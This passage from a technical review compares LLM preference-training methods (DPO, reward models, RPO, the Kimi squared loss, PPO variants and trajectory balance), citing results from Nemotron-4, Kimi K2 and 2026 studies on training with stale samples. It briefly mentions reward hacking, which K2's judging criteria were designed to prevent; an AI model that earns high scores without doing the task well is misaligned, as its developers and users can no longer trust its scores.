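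This advantage depends on an estimator that searches over subsets of features, which is impractical when d is large. A practical alternative has an error bound of order √(k · log(d)/n), but the lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least about d², and in that range it is smaller than the practical estimator's bound. The proof therefore doesn't establish an advantage for reward models trained in the usual way.

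The experimental results are consistent with this. With training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, especially with fewer comparisons.

Shi and colleagues also cite two 2024 comparisons of DPO with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues found that PPO was stronger when the reward was exact, and Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that PPO could beat DPO if the reward model was good.

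### What the explanations predict for reward distillation

Reward distillation uses a reward model but no fresh samples, so it could help distinguish between these explanations. Swamy and colleagues chose DPO for their experiments partly because they thought it was unclear how to use a reward model offline. One way would be to distill the online arm's reward model on the existing pairs, but neither they nor Tang and colleagues included such an arm.

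| Explanation for the on-policy lead | Prediction for reward distillation | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Responses must be likely under the current policy | Little or no gain over DPO on the same pairs | Shuffled online data with a preference model's labels |
| Fixed data cover too few responses | Still behind on-policy training, even with exact rewards | NVIDIA's runs with the true reward |
| DPO-style losses suit old data badly | A small gain at most, since IPO also has finite targets | Fine-tuning on winners instead of IPO |
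| Judging is easier to learn than writing | Ahead of DPO, and close to on-policy training if there are enough scored pairs | Fine-tuned model's summaries with a reward model's labels |
| Implicit rewards rely on particular tokens | Better on scored responses, but weak on paraphrases | Accuracy tests of implicit rewards, without distillation |
| The policy network is too limited | Can fail like DPO, even with exact rewards | The example with D, E and F |

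The generation-verification hypothesis gives the most distinctive prediction. If the main difficulty is learning to judge responses, a good reward model should solve it, and distillation could then use any number of unlabelled pairs. The available evidence is mostly against this. In the NVIDIA experiment, squared-loss regression on fixed data did worse than DPO even with exact rewards. However, those runs used only two or four responses per prompt, so they don't show how well regression could work with a much larger scored dataset.

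The two tests with learned labels also suggest that the on-policy lead comes from the samples rather than the reward model, but neither used score gaps. Tang and colleagues trained IPO only on which response won each pair, and Swamy and colleagues did the same with DPO. Fisch and colleagues used score gaps from a learned reward model, but they had no on-policy arm, so they couldn't measure how much distillation narrows the on-policy lead.

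## What developers of large models have used

NVIDIA and Moonshot AI have both trained large models with reward regression and published their recipes. NVIDIA used a fixed dataset, while Moonshot AI used samples generated during training. Their reports show what regression can do at full scale but include few controlled comparisons that isolate the effect of the loss.

### Nemotron-4 340B

The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA trained its open 340-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA used about 10,000 human-annotated examples to train a reward model that predicts ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, rather than fitting wins and losses with the Bradley-Terry formula. The score is a weighted sum of these ratings. Ratings of this kind suit a method that fits differences in score.

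To build its preference data, NVIDIA had several intermediate models write responses to each prompt. When the responses could be checked against a known answer or by a program, it labeled a correct response as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected. For other prompts, it first had a language model compare the responses, and later used the reward model instead. On a benchmark of difficult comparisons, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the language model 54%.

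NVIDIA began preference training with one pass of DPO over 160,000 pairs. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell steadily, and gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on another. To limit these problems, NVIDIA added a small supervised loss on the preferred responses.

The next stage used RPO with the KL distance on 300,000 pairs. It ran for three rounds, each starting from the latest policy and using it as the reference. NVIDIA switched to RPO because DPO keeps lowering the likelihood of rejected responses even when they are nearly as good as the preferred ones. With NVIDIA's reward multiplier of 1, a score gap of 0.2 gives a target probability of 0.55, whereas DPO would push the probability for the same pair towards 1.

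| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

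Every score was higher after the three rounds than before them. Most of the improvement came in the first round, including a 16.5-point gain on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can check.

These scores come from successive training stages of one model, so they aren't a controlled comparison of RPO with DPO. The RPO stage used almost twice as many pairs, a looser quality filter and a starting model already trained with DPO. A fair test would also have continued DPO on the same 300,000 pairs. In the later NVIDIA experiment by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, with matched data, offline KL regression was no better than DPO on chat prompts. The extra data and rounds may therefore explain much of Nemotron's gain.

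### Kimi K1.5 and K2

Moonshot AI first used its squared loss to train models for reasoning. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) based its rewards on checking answers against known solutions, with a penalty for length, so this was not preference training.

Du and colleagues also explain why they left out a value network. If a model makes a mistake partway through a long solution, then notices and corrects it, a good value network would penalise the mistaken step. They argue that exploring such steps teaches the model to recover from errors, so they reward the whole response. Their experiments compare the squared loss with ReST, which fine-tunes on the best responses and never directly lowers the probability of bad ones. The squared loss learned from fewer samples, but ReST isn't a PPO-style method.

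Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, was trained with the same loss, including its mean-reward baseline, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). This training covered both checkable tasks and preference-like judgements. Programs checked mathematics answers, ran tests on code and verified that responses followed instructions such as length limits. A separate judge model looked for factual claims that the given text didn't support. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compared pairs of its own responses using written criteria, some of which were meant to prevent reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task well).

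Moonshot AI prepared K2 to judge responses to subjective tasks by including preference data in its supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, it kept training K2's judgement on responses to checkable problems, hoping that the improvement would carry over to subjective tasks. The reward for subjective tasks therefore changed during training, so the convergence proofs for regression don't apply.

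The full recipe also included a token limit for each type of task, with a penalty for responses that exceeded it. A supervised loss on selected high-quality examples helped prevent forgetting. Sampling was more random at first, to encourage exploration, and less random later.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO in other models

OpenAI trained InstructGPT (2022) with PPO and a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) with several rounds of DPO. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, trained Tülu 3 (2024) with DPO on preferences, then with PPO on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 (2024) with GRPO, using rules to score checkable answers and a reward model for other tasks.

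| Model | Method | Responses | Source of the reward or labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | PPO | Fresh | Reward model |
| Llama 3 | DPO | Collected before each round | Human preferences |
| Tülu 3 | DPO, then PPO | Fixed, then fresh | AI preferences, then answer checks |
| Nemotron-4 340B | DPO, then KL regression | Fixed | Reward model and answer checks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GRPO | Fresh | Reward model and answer checks |
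| Kimi K1.5 | Squared loss | Fresh | Answer checks |
| Kimi K2 | Squared loss | Fresh | Answer checks and K2's own judgements |

Reports on reasoning models also describe PPO-style methods. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) lists DeepSeek-R1 as a model trained with GRPO and MiniMax-M1 as the source of CISPO, a more recent policy-gradient loss.

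K2 shows that the squared loss can train a trillion-parameter model on many kinds of task without the run failing. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous responses. The ranking was based on more than 3,000 votes, so the loss is unlikely to seriously harm open-ended conversation.

K2's ranking doesn't show that the model would have been worse with GRPO. The base model, data, rewards and supervised loss all contributed to the ranking. A company may also choose a loss because its engineers already have working code. Moonshot AI, for example, built K2's method on K1.5's. Companies also have little reason to publish failed runs, so a list of successful models is weak evidence of how often each method fails.

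Meta compared PPO with DPO for Llama 3 and reported that DPO needed less compute and performed better, especially at following instructions. Neither method is reward regression, so this result doesn't show how reward regression compares with PPO. All these recipes also predate the newest models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V4, and either company may have changed its method.

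### Why large systems train on old samples

Generating text is slow, but hardware does it more efficiently when it generates many responses at once. Xu and colleagues measured this on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. When they generated responses to 32 prompts and made a single update, training took 0.057 milliseconds per token, and generation accounted for 90% of that time. Generating responses to 512 prompts and splitting them into 16 updates cut the time to 0.013 milliseconds per token. The drawback is that by the sixteenth update, the policy has already changed 15 times since it generated the responses.

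Long responses are another source of old samples, especially if the model has to wait for a program or a web search. To avoid holding up the batch, both Kimi models use partial rollouts, in which the system pauses an unfinished response and continues it in the next round. The beginning and end of such a response come from different policies.

Other systems generate responses on some machines while training the policy on others. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with an 8-billion-parameter model. In the first, the generators finish a large batch with one version of the policy, and the trainers split the batch into several updates. In the second, called PipelineRL, the generators write continuously and receive new parameters after every update, even in the middle of a response. Both reached similar final performance, but PipelineRL used less compute because the hardware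 was idle less. It worked best when the trainers could get at most eight updates ahead of the generators.

### How the two methods cope

With good coverage, the pairwise squared loss has the same exact minimiser whichever policy generated the responses. It therefore needs no importance weights, the probability ratios that PPO-style methods use to correct for old samples. For the Kimi loss, the minimiser is only approximately the same, because no policy can fit all the targets exactly and the best fit depends on how often each response appears in the data.

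PPO-style methods need the ratios but limit them in different ways. PPO and GRPO clip them. Among newer approaches, masking removes every token whose ratio falls outside a set range, and CISPO caps a token's weight but keeps its gradient. GSPO calculates one length-adjusted ratio for the whole response instead of one for each token.

Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to long training runs on mathematics to estimate the performance ceilings of several of these losses, meaning how well they would perform with unlimited compute. The estimated ceilings were much higher for GSPO and CISPO than for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different upper and lower clip limits. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely also raised the estimated ceiling, from a 52% to a 61% success rate. This reduced the mismatch between the generating and training software, which had distorted the ratios. The researchers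 didn't test a regression loss, but one that uses probabilities from the generating software could be affected by the same mismatch.

Correcting the ratios still leaves a problem for methods with a value network. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token's advantage depends on what the old policy wrote next. In the earlier three-token example, the prediction errors were −0.1, 1.1 and 0.1, so with λ = 1 the first token had an advantage of 1.1, nearly all of it from the second token. If the current policy would rarely write that second token, the first one should get less credit.

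COPC multiplies each later error by a clipped probability ratio. Suppose the current policy is half as likely as the old one to write the second token, and the third token's ratio is 1. If the lower limit is 0.8, the second token's ratio is raised from 0.5 to 0.8, and the first token's advantage becomes −0.1 + 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.1 = 0.88. COPC also masks tokens with extreme ratios. Hu and colleagues found that a stronger setting for one of these corrections generally works best with a weaker setting for the other.

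COPC beat the best competing asynchronous method by 2.0 percentage points on mathematics with tools and by 2.8 points on search. Most of the competing methods collapsed late in training on search, while COPC stayed stable. Its gains persisted when samples were 64 updates old, and each step was 1.7 times as fast as in synchronous PPO.

Whole-response regression avoids this problem because its target uses the response's actual reward and no prediction of how the response will continue. The mean-reward baseline in the Kimi loss can still become outdated because it reflects how well the old policy performed.

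### Tests of regression on old samples

Two 2026 studies compare regression with PPO-style methods on old samples. Both use mathematics problems with checkable answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preference training. Preference training on old samples would have the same mismatch between the policy that produced the samples and the policy being trained. However, its reward model can also give bad responses overly high scores, a risk that exact answer checks largely remove.

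Xu and colleagues compared the Kimi loss with GRPO on two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The larger is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the policy and gave each response a reward of +1 if correct and −1 if not. The Kimi and GRPO runs made 16 updates per batch. The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 32 attempts at each problem. The ranges for the Kimi loss cover three values of β for the smaller model and two for the larger.

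| Method | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient, one update per batch | 18.5% | – |
| Kimi loss | 17.6–19.6% | 42.6–44.0% |

The Kimi loss clearly beat GRPO on both models at every β tested. But with fresh samples, an ordinary policy gradient did about as well as the Kimi loss on the 7B model. Regression therefore helped here mainly by allowing old samples to be reused without losing accuracy, which made training about 4.5 times as fast.

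The 12-point lead over GRPO on the 30B model also disappears when GSPO is the baseline. GRPO is known to be unstable on large mixture-of-experts models, and GSPO's designers created it partly to solve that problem. But on the 7B model, GSPO did no better than GRPO. The two examinations contain only 60 problems in total, so small differences in score mean little. Khatri and colleagues warn that a method that leads in short runs can fall behind with more compute.

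Fawkes and Hartford (2026) tested much older samples in *f-Trajectory Balance*. Trajectory balance comes from work on generating objects such as molecules with probability proportional to a reward. For language models, the standard version squares the difference between the policy's log-probability and that of the KL-regularised optimum, and estimates the unknown normaliser from the other responses to the same prompt. This version is the same as the pairwise squared loss over all the responses.

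Fawkes and Hartford show that other distances also work. Training with each distance on fresh samples follows the gradient of a different divergence between the policy and the optimal policy. Some of these divergences favour covering many good responses, while others favour concentrating on a few. On old samples, all the losses have the same exact minimiser if the data cover the optimal policy.

They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on school and competition mathematics. They ran each configuration for 300 steps with three random seeds, using samples that were 50 steps old. Standard GRPO didn't work at that delay, so they compared their losses with an optimised version of PPO that included CISPO's capped weights and changes from DAPO. The trajectory-balance losses used no clipping, masking or importance weights.

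PPO's results were inconsistent across model families, which Fawkes and Hartford attribute to instability on old samples. The trajectory-balance losses trained the same models and differed mainly in how they balanced reward against variety in the responses. These results support regression when samples are very old, but samples 50 steps old are well beyond the eight-step limit that worked best for Khatri and colleagues. A developer can also avoid much of the problem by using fresher samples.
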